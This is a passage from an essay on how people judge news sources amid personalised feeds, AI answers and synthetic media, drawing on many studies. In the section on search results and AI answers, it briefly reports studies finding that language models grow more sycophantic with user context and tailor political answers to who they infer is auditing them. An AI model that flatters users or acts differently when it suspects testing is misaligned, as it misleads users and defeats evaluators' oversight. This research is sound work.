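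She knows that her reasoning is often wrong, but she assumes that it does not lean to either side (b = 0). She therefore attributes all the agreement to the truth, and divides it by a to calculate the source's accuracy.

learned trust = (aα + bβ) ÷ a = α + bβ/a

If either she or the source is unbiased, the last term is zero and she learns the source's true accuracy. Otherwise she trusts the source too much or too little, by bβ/a. This error is larger when her own reasoning is poor, because a is in the denominator.

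Suppose her accuracy is only 0.2 and her bias is 0.15. A neutral source has an accuracy of 0.8, and a slanted one has an accuracy of 0.4 and a bias of 0.6. An opposed person has the same accuracy as she does and a bias of −0.15.

| | Neutral source, either person | Slanted source, like-minded person | Slanted source, opposed person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when a = 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.17 | −0.01 |
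| Learned trust when a = 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Agreement when a = 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Learned trust when a = 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.18 |

The like-minded person trusts the slanted source more, even though the neutral one is twice as accurate. Her own views are so unreliable that she agrees little with either source. She agrees with the slanted one slightly more often, and dividing by 0.2 makes that small difference five times as large. The opposed person thinks the slanted source is slightly worse than useless. If both people's accuracy rises to 0.4 and their biases stay the same, both trust the neutral source most.

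The ranking depends on the ratio of her bias to her accuracy, b/a. With these two sources, the slanted one ranks higher whenever that ratio is more than two-thirds. In the example it is 0.75, so raising her accuracy from 0.2 to 0.23 would reverse the ranking.

These figures describe where trust would settle after unlimited experience, and real people have far less. If her own accuracy is 0.2, her estimate of a source's accuracy would typically be off by about 0.5 after 100 stories, so it would be nearly worthless. To reduce the error to 0.05, she would need about 10,000 stories, or one a day for 27 years. Her trust in an outlet must therefore depend heavily on her initial opinion of it. The formula is more useful for showing which way experience pushes people's trust than for predicting where it will end up.

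Some evidence points that way. *Study finds little agreement between Republicans and Democrats on media sources* (Bauder) reports a Pew survey about 30 news sources, in which only Forbes and The Wall Street Journal had more trust than distrust among supporters of both US parties. The model would predict something like this, but years of politicians attacking particular outlets could also produce it. Levy (2019) offers the related explanation that people look for signs that a speaker is competent and well-meaning, but in a deeply politicised debate, merely making a claim can mark the speaker as unreliable.

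People can disagree about outlets and still recognise the truth. In *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?*, Angelucci and Prat (2024) gave Americans a true political news story and a fake one, in monthly surveys with 15,000 participants. Of the participants, 47% confidently chose the true story, only 3% confidently chose the fake one, and the other half were uncertain. Whatever standards they used, they were much more likely to be unsure than confidently wrong, at least about major stories.

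### Starting from nothing

The model also makes the first premise precise. Suppose the person has no views of her own and hears only from sources. If there is one source, her opinion of its accuracy never changes, because she has nothing to compare its reports with. If there are several, she can see which ones agree, but not whether they agree on the truth, because the reports could be exactly the same if every true answer were reversed.

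Gentzkow and colleagues prove that such a person can never rule out that a source is perfectly accurate, that it is worthless, or that it is perfectly wrong. If she began by thinking sources were as likely to point away from the truth as towards it, she would learn nothing about the questions themselves, however many reports she heard.

A learner does not need to trust very much to get started. Suppose she believes only that three sources make their mistakes independently and that each is right more often than chance. She can then work out how accurate they are from the correlations between them, without knowing anything about the subject. For example, if their accuracies, measured as correlation with the truth, are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the best source will have a correlation of 0.40 with each of the others, and those two will have a correlation of 0.25 with each other. If she multiplies 0.40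 by 0.40, divides by 0.25 and takes the square root, she gets 0.8, the best source's accuracy.

The method fails badly if the learner wrongly assumes the sources are independent. If one of the weaker sources copies the other, the correlation between them is 1, and the same calculation gives the best source an accuracy of 0.4 and the two copies an accuracy of 1. Anyone whose feed is full of accounts that repeat each other is at serious risk of this error. A learner therefore needs only a few prior beliefs, but they must include some correct idea of where reports come from.

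### Seeing several sides

Gentzkow and colleagues show that following sources from different sides, an obvious remedy for slanted trust, can reduce disagreement, leave it unchanged or increase it.

For example, suppose two people have an accuracy of 0.2 and biases of 0.15 and −0.15. In this version of the model, they know which answer each political side prefers but must estimate how accurate their own reasoning is. They can overestimate it by mistaking the effects of bias for signs of accuracy. Both estimate it at 0.25, so they give even a perfectly accurate neutral outlet a trust of only 0.80.

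Suppose they can choose between that neutral outlet and two slanted ones, one towards each side. If the slanted outlets have an accuracy of 0.6 and a bias of 0.8, each person gives the one on their own side a trust of 0.96. If each person follows only one outlet, they will choose that one, and their disagreement about the facts will be 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. If both follow all three outlets, it falls to 0.36.

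If the slanted outlets are so extreme that their accuracy is only 0.2, with a bias of 0.98, each person gives the one on their own side a trust of 0.75, less than they give the neutral outlet. People who follow only one outlet all choose the neutral one and don't disagree, but if they follow all three, disagreement rises to 0.36.

People who see everything disagree equally in both cases because they do not take the three reports at face value. Each person gives every report the weight that best fits their own reasoning, which produces a mixture with the slant they find most convincing. Few people could do this as exactly as in the model, but people who see the other side's news mainly as proof of how wrong that side is do something similar.

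Competition between outlets can have a similar effect. In the model, a single outlet that needs the trust of both sides stays neutral, but when many outlets compete, some adopt exactly the slant that their audience trusts most. For the like-minded person here, that would be an outlet with an accuracy of 0.8 and a bias of 0.6, which she would trust completely. A personalised system with enough data about her could in principle supply that mixture of accuracy and bias without a separate outlet for people like her.

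### When the truth does come out

All these results depend on the assumption that people never learn the true answer, which is clearly false for many subjects. Anyone can see whether a weather forecast or football prediction was right, or whether a car repair worked, as in Goldman's examples. If the answers to a fair sample of a source's questions became known, a learner could compare its reports with the truth directly, and her own bias would no longer matter. In the long run she would find that the slanted source has an accuracy of 0.4.

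She would also learn much faster. After 100 questions with known answers, her estimate of that source's accuracy would typically be off by about 0.08, compared with about 0.5 when she has only her own views. She learns as much from one question whose answer becomes known as from more than 30 whose answers never do. So even occasional feedback could be valuable, though how much of it people get in daily life is a separate question.

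Feedback has limits, however. The questions that get answered may not be a fair sample of what a source covers. Some answers come too late to be useful, such as whether a diet prevents cancer over 20 years. People learn many others only from another source, which they also have to judge. A source also has to exist long enough to build a track record, and a fraudster who abandons a fake doctor's account after a month and starts another will never have one.

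The model's other main assumption is that people think their own reasoning is unbiased. This is fairly realistic, since psychologists have found that people notice bias in others more readily than in themselves. Gentzkow and colleagues also show that their main results still hold if people believe they have a small bias.

The model also assumes, perhaps too generously, that a person's own reasoning is separate from the source, so that the two agree only because of the truth or a shared bias. But if someone got most of her ideas about diet from one health channel, the channel will agree with her very often, and that agreement is almost no evidence of its accuracy.

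People can also judge unfamiliar outlets against a familiar one, a case that *Learning News Bias* (Hu, Kovach and Li, 2023) analyses in a separate model. Suppose a man has grown up watching a conservative channel and thinks it is one point less conservative than it is. He corrects too little for its slant, so he believes the truth is more conservative than it is, and an unfamiliar neutral outlet seems liberal to him. If the channel's random errors have a quarter of the variance of the truth itself, he will place every unfamiliar outlet 0.8 points too far towards the liberal side. This error stays the same however accurate those outlets are, because it comes from the standard he compares them with.

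### What subject knowledge could do

If people judge sources by their own reasoning, better reasoning about a subject should make them better judges of its sources. In the worked example, the like-minded person gives the slanted source 0.45 more trust than it deserves. Doubling her accuracy halves this excess to about 0.23. A biology course could therefore improve source evaluation without mentioning sources, which is a different approach from most media-literacy lessons. Gentzkow and colleagues similarly suggest improving scientific literacy, which they hope would reduce bias, and giving more prominence to sources that both sides trust.

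In the model, knowledge helps only if bias does not grow along with it. If the person's accuracy and bias both doubled, b/a would stay the same and so would her misplaced trust. This could happen, because someone who knows more about a subject can also find more arguments for what they already want to believe. In 2017, Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff found that Americans with more education and greater scientific literacy were more polarised about climate change, human evolution and stem cell research. They found little polarisation about genetically modified food or nanotechnology. Their data cannot show that education caused the polarisation, but the pattern is a reason not to expect too much from science lessons on subjects that are already political.

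The case for subject knowledge is stronger where people have no side to defend, as with most claims about fruit and tumours. But nobody can study every subject they will read about, so schools would probably do best to teach ideas that apply to many claims, such as why doctors compare treated patients with untreated ones. A student who understands that would see why a grateful comment under Dr Gómez's video is poor evidence, and could apply the same reasoning to claims about a supplement or an injection.

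## Shared experience: what people lose when each sees something different

People often learn from someone else that a source was wrong, so it would be serious if personalisation removed the shared experience people could compare, as the pessimist's second premise claims. Shared experience helps people judge sources in three ways, which personalisation affects unequally. People can compare a report with an event they witnessed together, correct each other's mistakes, and build a common record of which sources turned out to be right.

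### One fire, one newspaper, a thousand feeds

Suppose a warehouse burns down in a town of 5,000 adults, all of whom read the local newspaper. The next day, the paper reports that the fire engines took 40 minutes to arrive. Ten residents were watching from across the road and know that the engines took about 15.

These ten can compare the report with the event. They can also compare their memories with each other, so none of them has to wonder whether they misread their watch.

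Witnesses who notice the mistake can then correct it for everyone else. Their neighbours have all read the same report, so anyone who hears "it was 15 minutes" knows which claim is wrong. If a witness writes to the editor, the newspaper can print a correction that reaches most of the original report's readers.

Finally, the mistake becomes part of a common record. When the newspaper accuses the fire brigade of something else a year later, people bring up the warehouse. Someone new to the town can learn about the newspaper's record without having seen the fire.

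Now suppose that the newspaper has closed, and the residents learn about the fire from a thousand different posts and AI summaries, each with five readers. In some the delay is 40 minutes, in others it is 14, and in one the cause is arson. The ten witnesses can still compare what they read with what they saw, but only about ten of the thousand versions will reach a witness, leaving 990 with no reader who was there. A witness who tells a neighbour that the delay was 15 minutes may be correcting something the neighbour never read. Knowing that one account was wrong about the fire is also little use to anyone except its other four readers.

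This example exaggerates the problem, because the thousand versions may not be independent. If they all repeat one mistaken statement from the fire brigade, a single correction deals with all of them. If the newspaper survives, one resident may see its report on the fire while another sees its report on school budgets, but both are still learning about the same newspaper.

A common record therefore depends on people sharing sources, but they need not read the same articles. If each resident can check two reports a year, one person would need 50 years to check 100 of them. Fifty residents could do it in one year by checking different reports and pooling their results. Personalised selection among established outlets damages this record far less than a stream of disposable accounts like Dr Gómez's.

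### Arendt and Sunstein on a common world

In her 1967 essay "Truth and Politics", the political theorist Hannah Arendt explained why witnesses matter. She distinguished facts from truths that people can reach by reasoning. Someone who forgets a geometry proof can work it out again, but nobody can work out how long the fire engines took, because it could easily have been otherwise. Such facts survive only if people who know them keep talking about them or leave records. One of her examples is Trotsky's part in the Russian Revolution, which Soviet history books left out. Arendt thought that when lies constantly replace facts, people stop being sure of anything rather than come to believe the lies, which is close to general distrust.

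In *The Human Condition* (1958), Hannah Arendt compares the common world to a table, which both connects and separates the people sitting around it. People can be confident that something is real when others see the same thing from different positions, so Arendt did not want everyone to have the same view. She would not have been satisfied with a town where everyone had read the same bulletin about a fire but nobody had seen it. By her standard, showing people different opinions about the fire does no harm, but it is harmful if they no longer have a shared event to disagree about.

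In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that general-interest media, such as daily newspapers and broadcasters, expose people to subjects and views they would not have chosen and give strangers common experiences to talk about. He argues that a perfectly personalised service would do neither. Sunstein is mainly interested in democracy, but unplanned encounters also help people notice errors. A resident who opens the newspaper only for the football results may notice that it misreported a local fire.

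However, general-interest media can also give everyone the same mistake. In April 1989, a crush at the Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield led to the deaths of 97 Liverpool supporters. Four days later, *The Sun*, a national tabloid, published false allegations that supporters had robbed the victims and urinated on police officers. Thousands of people from Liverpool had been at the match, and much of the city began a boycott of the newspaper that has lasted for decades. Most readers elsewhere did not know anyone who had been there, and *The Sun* did not make a full apology until 2012. Sharing a newspaper was not enough to correct the error across the country, and it was corrected quickly only where readers knew and trusted witnesses.

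### When other voices are missing and when they are distrusted

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's distinction between epistemic bubbles and echo chambers helps to explain when contact with other people's information is useful. In "Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles" (2020), he defines an epistemic bubble as a group or network that leaves out relevant voices, perhaps by accident. Someone whose friends all work in the same industry may never hear the case against it. In an echo chamber, people hear from outsiders but have learned to distrust them.

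Exposure to a missing argument can burst a bubble, because people can then consider it, but it may do nothing to an echo chamber. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that a healer is honest, and believes that doctors denounce 90% of frauds and 10% of honest healers. When a doctor denounces this healer, she should lower her estimate to 10%. But suppose the healer has already convinced her that doctors also denounce 90% of honest healers, to protect their income. The denunciation is then equally likely whether the healer is honest or a fraud, so her estimate stays at 50%. If she also thinks that doctors overlook many frauds and denounce only 60% of them, the doctor's criticism becomes evidence for the healer, and her estimate rises to 60%.

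Nguyen thinks that people in this position need to rebuild trust in outsiders before they can learn from them. He discusses Derek Black, who grew up in a prominent white nationalist family and left the movement after a Jewish fellow student began inviting Black to Friday dinners. This is a single case, but it illustrates why showing people more sources may not be enough.

Gallup/Knight Foundation's *NewsLens 2020* (2021) comes close to testing what happens when people share the same information. Between July and November 2020, a news site built for the study offered 1,550 users the same pool of about 100 articles a day from 11 American outlets. For every 100 articles that supporters of a party opened, 36 came from outlets friendly to their side, 33 from neutral outlets and 31 from hostile ones. Few of these users were in a bubble, but they rated articles from friendly outlets 1.37 stars higher,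 out of five, than articles from hostile ones. When the site hid the outlets' names, the difference fell to 0.51 stars, so more than half of the original difference came from seeing the name.

These users agreed little across party lines in their ratings. When people outside a reader's party rated an article one star higher, the reader tended to rate it only 0.19 stars higher. In the 2017 round of the study, there was no such relationship. The users were online volunteers and rated trust or quality rather than accuracy, but the results suggest that removing personalisation would not be enough to make people agree about sources.

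### How different people's feeds are

In 2011, the activist Eli Pariser warned that personalisation would enclose each person in a "filter bubble" of agreeable information. Researchers have since generally found less separation than he predicted, though the results for short-video feeds are harder to interpret.

In *What's Political on TikTok?*, Greenfield, Wang and colleagues asked 366 American adults in 2023 to label videos in their own TikTok feeds. Of the 15,154 labels, 37% were for videos that more than one participant had seen. This counts videos shared with any other participant, so any two people could have far less in common. The totals imply that about 1,770 videos had more than one viewer, with an average of about three each. If those viewers were spread evenly across the videos, there would be only one shared video for every 11 pairs of participants. The figure would be higher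 if a few videos had reached many participants, or if people had watched for longer, since each labelled only about 41 videos.

Some uses of shared experience need more overlap than others. Two sisters can discuss a video only if both have seen it, and that may be rare. A public correction needs only one knowledgeable viewer to notice the mistake, and popular videos have plenty of viewers. *Shorter Is Different* (2024) reports that the most popular 0.1% of videos on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, received 58.8% of all views. But that 0.1% was roughly 270,000 videos, so two neighbours could watch only these and still have seen few of the same ones.

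Feeds can differ even when users behave the same way. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of automated accounts that behaved identically. The hashtags in their feeds were only 10% similar on average, compared with 35% in a study more than three years earlier. But these figures depend heavily on how similarity is measured, and this measure is very strict. Even videos within a single account's feed were only about 20% similar to each other. When the researchers instead counted two videos as similar if they shared any hashtag, similarity between comparable accounts in a related test rose to 80–90%.

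Feeds seem to become more individual over time. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) analysed viewing histories donated by 100 TikTok users, using an AI model to sort the videos into 100 groups by content. On a typical day, people spent about half their viewing time on their top five groups. But about four of those five changed from one day to the next, and over six months a person's top five groups took up only about a fifth of their time. Meanwhile, the videos that TikTok recommended became less popular and more specialised. Two friends might therefore both see videos about vaccines, but in different months, so neither could usefully ask the other about them.

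Political differences between people's feeds are often smaller than people imagine. NYU's *What's in your TikTok feed?* reports that men were 12.5% more likely than women to see videos about Donald Trump during the 2024 US election campaign. If 40 of every 100 women saw one, for example, 45 of every 100 men would have. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to run 1,120 accounts on X just after that election. X's algorithmic feed showed both left-leaning and right-leaning users more right-leaning posts than a chronological feed of the accounts they followed did, and it showed right-leaning users fewer left-leaning posts. So the two groups saw different mixtures of posts, but the algorithm promoted some right-leaning material to both.

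Large events can also reach people whose feeds otherwise differ. One user of the Chinese app Xiaohongshu, quoted in *Making Sense of Audience Change* (2026), said a friend's homepage was completely different from their own. Yet other users kept seeing posts about the football World Cup even after trying to get rid of them.

These studies count videos and hashtags and measure political slant, but they do not show how many sources two people share, which matters more for a common record.

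### Search results and AI answers

Search results have differed much less between people than the filter-bubble idea suggests. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) cites an earlier study in which personalisation changed an average of 11.7% of Google's results, largely because of location. *Google, How Should I Vote?* (2024) describes research showing that even people who search for politically different phrases tend to get similar results. But this may be changing. *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025) notes that early audits found no significant effect of a user's politics on search results, while some later ones did, especially in the news stories at the top of the page.

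AI answers add another kind of difference, because people use different systems. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared five systems using 1,000 real search queries on each of 11 topics. The systems included ordinary Google search, Google's AI Overviews (the AI summaries above its search results) and an OpenAI model with web search. The study listed the 100 websites that each system cited most often. The OpenAI model and Google search had about 40 of these websites in common, an overlap of 25% (the number of websites on both lists divided by the number on either). Google search and AI Overviews had about 81 in common, an overlap of 68%.

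Two sisters who ask different systems the same question may therefore get answers based on quite different sources. However, the audit compared systems and did not test personalisation, and it sent the Google queries from one fixed location. Different websites can also support the same answer, and Wikipedia was the most-cited website on every system. If one sister finds an error in Wikipedia, knowing about it can still help the other.

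*ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models give different people different answers to the same question. In November 2025, the researchers asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as gun control and vaccine safety, and repeated every request for 100 fictional Americans. Because chatbots' answers vary even for the same user, the researchers also asked one question 100 times on behalf of one person. In 20 of the 25 models, answers varied more between people than between repeated requests for the same person.

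The answers varied mostly in emphasis. When asked whether the US–Mexico border was secure, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max model began some answers with facts about border enforcement and others with geography. The people who got the enforcement answers were 39 on average, compared with 21 for the others. The names of organisations and places in the answers were more stable, and varied more between people than between repeated requests in only 14 of the 25 models. The repeated requests covered only one topic, genetically modified food, which weakens the comparison because some topics produce more varied answers than others.

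Personalisation changes opinions and advice much more than it changes factual answers. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models using simulated user profiles with details such as age, health and preferences. On questions with a fixed answer, such as maths problems, adding a profile reduced accuracy by at most 4.3%. But on questions where an answer could favour one side, reversing the preference in the profile made 94.8% of the answers switch sides.

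Advice also became narrower. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the options that would have been useful to a particular person when it had no profile, but only 34% when it had one. People who never see an option cannot ask anyone else about it, although a shorter list can be convenient. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports a related tendency for models to agree with users more when given more context about them.

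Real chatbot memory can have similar effects. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, presented ChatGPT with views typical of Republican or Democratic voters on issues such as abortion and gun rights, then asked it eight questions on other subjects. The answers for the Republican user mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, and those for the Democratic user mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. The study was small, with three accounts and an older model. ChatGPT also saved the views to memory only after the researchers discussed the issues with it, and not when they merely repeated the statements.

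If the woman whose father has cancer has told a chatbot that she prefers natural remedies, it will probably still tell her that fruit does not cure cancer. But it may suggest different treatments to her and her sister to ask the oncologist about. The sisters would then find it harder to keep a shared record of how good the chatbot's advice is, because its answers to one would not show how well it had advised the other.

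Professional testers have the same difficulty. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) describes tests on six models in which only the identity of the person asking changed. It warns that a model's political bias score may partly reflect who the model infers is testing it. A published score may therefore be a poor guide to what an ordinary user will see.

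### Whether talking to other people helps

Having something in common to discuss is useful only if discussion improves people's judgement, which it often does when a good argument can settle the question. In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of those who worked alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. Someone who sees the answer can usually explain it to the others, who can then check the reasoning.

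Discussion can also help with factual estimates. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked a live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Some of the audience then discussed the questions in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

Seeing other people's answers without hearing their reasons is riskier. In an experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011), 144 students in Zurich estimated facts about Switzerland and could see what others had answered. Their estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group, and the students became more confident. Comments under a health video may have the same effect, since a viewer sees that many people agree but not whether any of them has good reasons.

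Independence matters among friends as it does among experts. If three friends are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 78% of the time. If all three repeat the same post, the figure stays at 70%. But if each is right only 40% of the time, independent voting lowers the figure to 35%.

This gives personalisation one possible advantage. Friends with different feeds are less likely to have picked up the same mistake, so their agreement is stronger evidence. But they benefit only if they tell each other what they have seen. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Most groups chose the best candidate when every member had all the information. Fewer than a quarter did when each member knew different things in that candidate's favour, because the groups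 tended to discuss what everybody already knew. Li Lu and colleagues (2012) combined 65 such studies and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the right solution than groups with full information. People with personalised feeds are in a similar position, but nobody has asked them to discuss what they have seen.

People can learn from each other even about politically charged topics. Joshua Becker and colleagues (2019) asked Americans to estimate politically charged facts, then showed them the average answers of a few other people from their own party. Their estimates became more accurate, and the two parties moved closer together. But in an earlier experiment, Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues (2018) asked people to forecast Arctic sea ice from a NASA graph and let them see estimates from supporters of both parties. Seeing these estimates improved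 people's forecasts, but not when party logos appeared on the screen. People seem to learn more readily from each other's answers when nothing reminds them of their party allegiance.

Experiments show that correcting a false claim can help onlookers more than the person corrected. Leticia Bode and Emily Vraga (2018) showed people a simulated Facebook feed containing a false claim that genetically modified mosquitoes had caused the Zika outbreak. Comments from other users that corrected the claim and linked to evidence reduced belief in it. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues (2021) used Twitter accounts to reply to 2,000 users who had shared false political news, politely pointing out the error and linking to a fact-check. Afterwards, those users shared news from slightly less reliable sources, and their posts became more partisan and more toxic. A correction may therefore mainly help the other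 people who read it, but no one else sees the answer a chatbot gives a user in private.

Most of these experiments tested whether people got facts right, not whether they became better at judging sources. If someone learns from a friend that a post about Zika was false, they have learned about the source only if they also remember who posted it.

### What family, school and work can still provide

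Personalisation harms correction most, because correction depends on people having seen the same claim. A knowledgeable critic can still come across a false claim in a widely shared video, but a false claim in an AI answer with a single reader will be corrected only if that reader shows it to someone. The woman can easily send her sister the fruit video or read the chatbot's answer aloud at dinner, but she has to suspect a mistake first, whereas a neighbour could have pointed out the newspaper's mistake about the fire without being asked.

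People can still check reports against events they have witnessed almost as well as before. Members of a family know what happened at their own hospital appointment, and colleagues know whether a report about their employer is accurate. A nurse may be able to tell her whole family that a popular video misrepresents how her ward works. These checks have always covered only a small part of what people read about. Few readers of a town newspaper, for example, could check its foreign news.

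The common record survives for sources that last and that many people use, such as newspapers, broadcasters and Wikipedia. It is weak for disposable accounts, and uncertain for chatbots whose answers depend on the user. Families and workplaces can keep their own small records. If a relative has recommended three useless supplements, the family will probably be less likely to trust a fourth recommendation. But such a record is only as good as the checking behind it, and a family can just as easily pass on a distrust of all doctors.

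Schools are particularly well placed to help because they can create shared experience deliberately. A teacher can give 30 pupils the same article, or ask them all to put the same question to their own chatbots and compare the answers. The pupils would then have the common object that Arendt thought people needed, and 30 perspectives on it. Their parents may benefit too. In the Indian state of Bihar, a course for children also improved their parents' judgement.

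The pessimist therefore overstates the second premise. Personalisation makes shared experience less automatic, and people who live alone or have left school may have few chances to replace it. But most people still have someone to compare notes with, and their feeds and search results overlap enough for them to do so.

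## Appearance: telling real from synthetic by looking

The woman could send Dr Gómez's video to her sister and ask whether he looks real, but her sister may not be able to tell either. The pessimist's third premise is that synthetic content has made appearance uninformative. This is nearly true of the best AI images, but people can still tell real video and voices from synthetic ones somewhat better than by guessing. The premise also matters less than it seems to, because people can lie in a real video or generate a picture of something true.

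### Why visual cues expire

Early image generators often produced hands with extra or merged fingers. Suppose that 60% of their pictures of people had a strange-looking hand, compared with 2% of photographs, where the angle can make a normal hand look odd. If a viewer sees equal numbers of each, a picture with a strange-looking hand is 97% likely to be synthetic, and one with normal-looking hands is 71% likely to be a photograph.

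If the generators improve until only 0.5% of their pictures have strange hands, a strange hand will be four times as common in photographs as in synthetic pictures, so only 20% of pictures with one will be synthetic. A viewer who still treats strange hands as a sign of a synthetic picture will dismiss real photographs. She will also find normal hands reassuring, although they will be about equally common in both kinds of picture.

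These figures are invented, but generators have improved in this way. CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* quotes an expert who said in July 2026 that distorted fingers, unnatural eyes and other obvious flaws had largely disappeared. Das's *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, written for the research group Epoch AI, reports that US adults recognised about 71% of images from early versions of the generator Midjourney, but only 54% of those from models released since 2025.

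Suppose a viewer thinks a quarter of the pictures in her feed are synthetic, and one of them looks synthetic to her. If people recognise real photographs as accurately as synthetic images, she should raise her estimate of the chance that this picture is synthetic from 25% to 45% at the older accuracy rate, but only to 28% at the newer one.

People also rely on cues that never worked. In 2023, Elizabeth Miller, Amy Dawel and colleagues found that people judged AI-generated white faces to be human 66% of the time, compared with 51% for photographs of real white people. Participants took regular proportions and a familiar look as signs of a real person, but both were more common in the AI faces.

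### How well untrained people do

Results for images depend heavily on which images the researchers choose. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used deliberately difficult Midjourney pictures, and its 165 participants got 54% right. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested 1,664 people on portraits that ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 produced in July 2025. Participants got 85% right, and those who looked at skin texture or noticed a painting-like appearance did better. Accuracy fell with age, especially on phones, where the trend implies a gap of about 24 points between 25-year-olds and 65-year-olds.

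In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 US adults silent videos of everyday scenes for *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026). Half were generated with Midjourney, OpenAI's Sora 2 or Google's Veo 3. Participants correctly classified 61.5% of the AI videos and 63.5% of the filmed ones, with no overall leaning towards either answer.

*Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) found similar overall accuracy (60%) among 87 people, but participants recognised only 43% of the clips that Veo 3 had generated from a written description and mistook about half of the real nature footage for AI. The 43% figure is based on only six clips, and might have been different with another six. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers judged more than 16,000 generated clips from nine sources and got 60.3% right, with "uncertain" counted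 as wrong.

People have about as much trouble with voices. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 players of an online listening game recognised 71% of synthetic clips overall but 61% of those from commercial systems, which a fraudster could most easily use. Imitations of a particular person can be more convincing. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes tests in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80% of the time. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), listeners did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech, though there were only 47 of them.

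Most people cannot recognise AI text either. In experiments that Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman published in 2023, people who read online profiles correctly judged whether a human or an older language model had written them only 50–52% of the time. They took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human author. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat by text with a human and an AI model for five minutes, then say which was human. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona.

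However, experience can make a large difference. Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025) gave 300 articles to five people who often used AI for writing. The group's majority vote was wrong on only one article, even though the AI-generated ones came from leading models of the time. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) suggests that online groups that examine an item together may succeed where individuals fail.

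People are also poor judges of their own ability. In the video study by Xue and colleagues, the least accurate quarter of participants got 45% right, slightly worse than guessing. On average, they had expected to get 59% right and to do better than most other people. Participants who rated their AI literacy highly did better but overestimated themselves more.

### Lessons in looking

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons on AI images. The researchers recruited 1,200 US adults and analysed the results of 1,112. One group read tips about five kinds of error, including impossible anatomy, wrong shadows and objects that could not work. A second read the same tips with example pictures, and a third played a game of clicking on the errors. A fourth did ten rounds of practice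 with feedback, and a fifth read a paragraph on how image generators work. A control group had no lesson.

Everyone then judged five photographs and ten AI images. The AI images were either made with DALL-E 3 or Midjourney or were fakes that had gone viral. Two weeks later, 764 of the participants judged a new set. The researchers repeated the whole experiment with 600 more people in a validation study whose analysis they had specified in advance.

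| Percentage judged correctly | Main study: AI images | Main study: photographs | Main study: AI images, two weeks later | Validation: AI images | Validation: photographs | Validation: AI images, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 61.3 | 84.0 | 63.5 | 68.5 | 83.3 | 68.9 |
| Written tips | 68.8 | 83.0 | 68.1 | 79.8 | 77.7 | 75.8 |
| Tips with pictures | 74.3 | 80.0 | 68.4 | 81.1 | 83.1 | 77.5 |
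| Game | 65.7 | 81.4 | 61.5 | 77.7 | 74.8 | 75.1 |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0 | 84.3 | 63.6 | 69.2 | 85.0 | 74.9 |
| How generators work | 64.5 | 84.0 | 64.0 | 71.8 | 80.2 | 69.3 |

Tips with pictures worked best, raising accuracy on AI images by 13 points in both studies. After two weeks, the remaining gain was statistically significant only in the validation study.

Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not generally make people more suspicious of real images, but the evidence for this is weak. In the main study, people who saw the tips with pictures scored 4 points lower on photographs than the control group, with a margin of error running from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 1. If the loss really is 4 points, the lesson reduces mistakes only for people who see at least one synthetic image for every three photographs. In the validation study, the game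 raised accuracy on AI images by 9 points but lowered it on photographs by nearly as much, so players became more suspicious of images in general but hardly better at telling the two kinds apart.

According to Geissler and colleagues, the earlier tips tested in *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* (Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu, 2025) also made people worse at recognising real images.

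A longer lesson for professionals had the opposite effect. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested a 30-minute presentation on 32 analysts who worked for the US government in 2024. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended the presentation and judged 40 more. Half saw the sets in reverse order, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets would not look like learning. The AI images came from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion.

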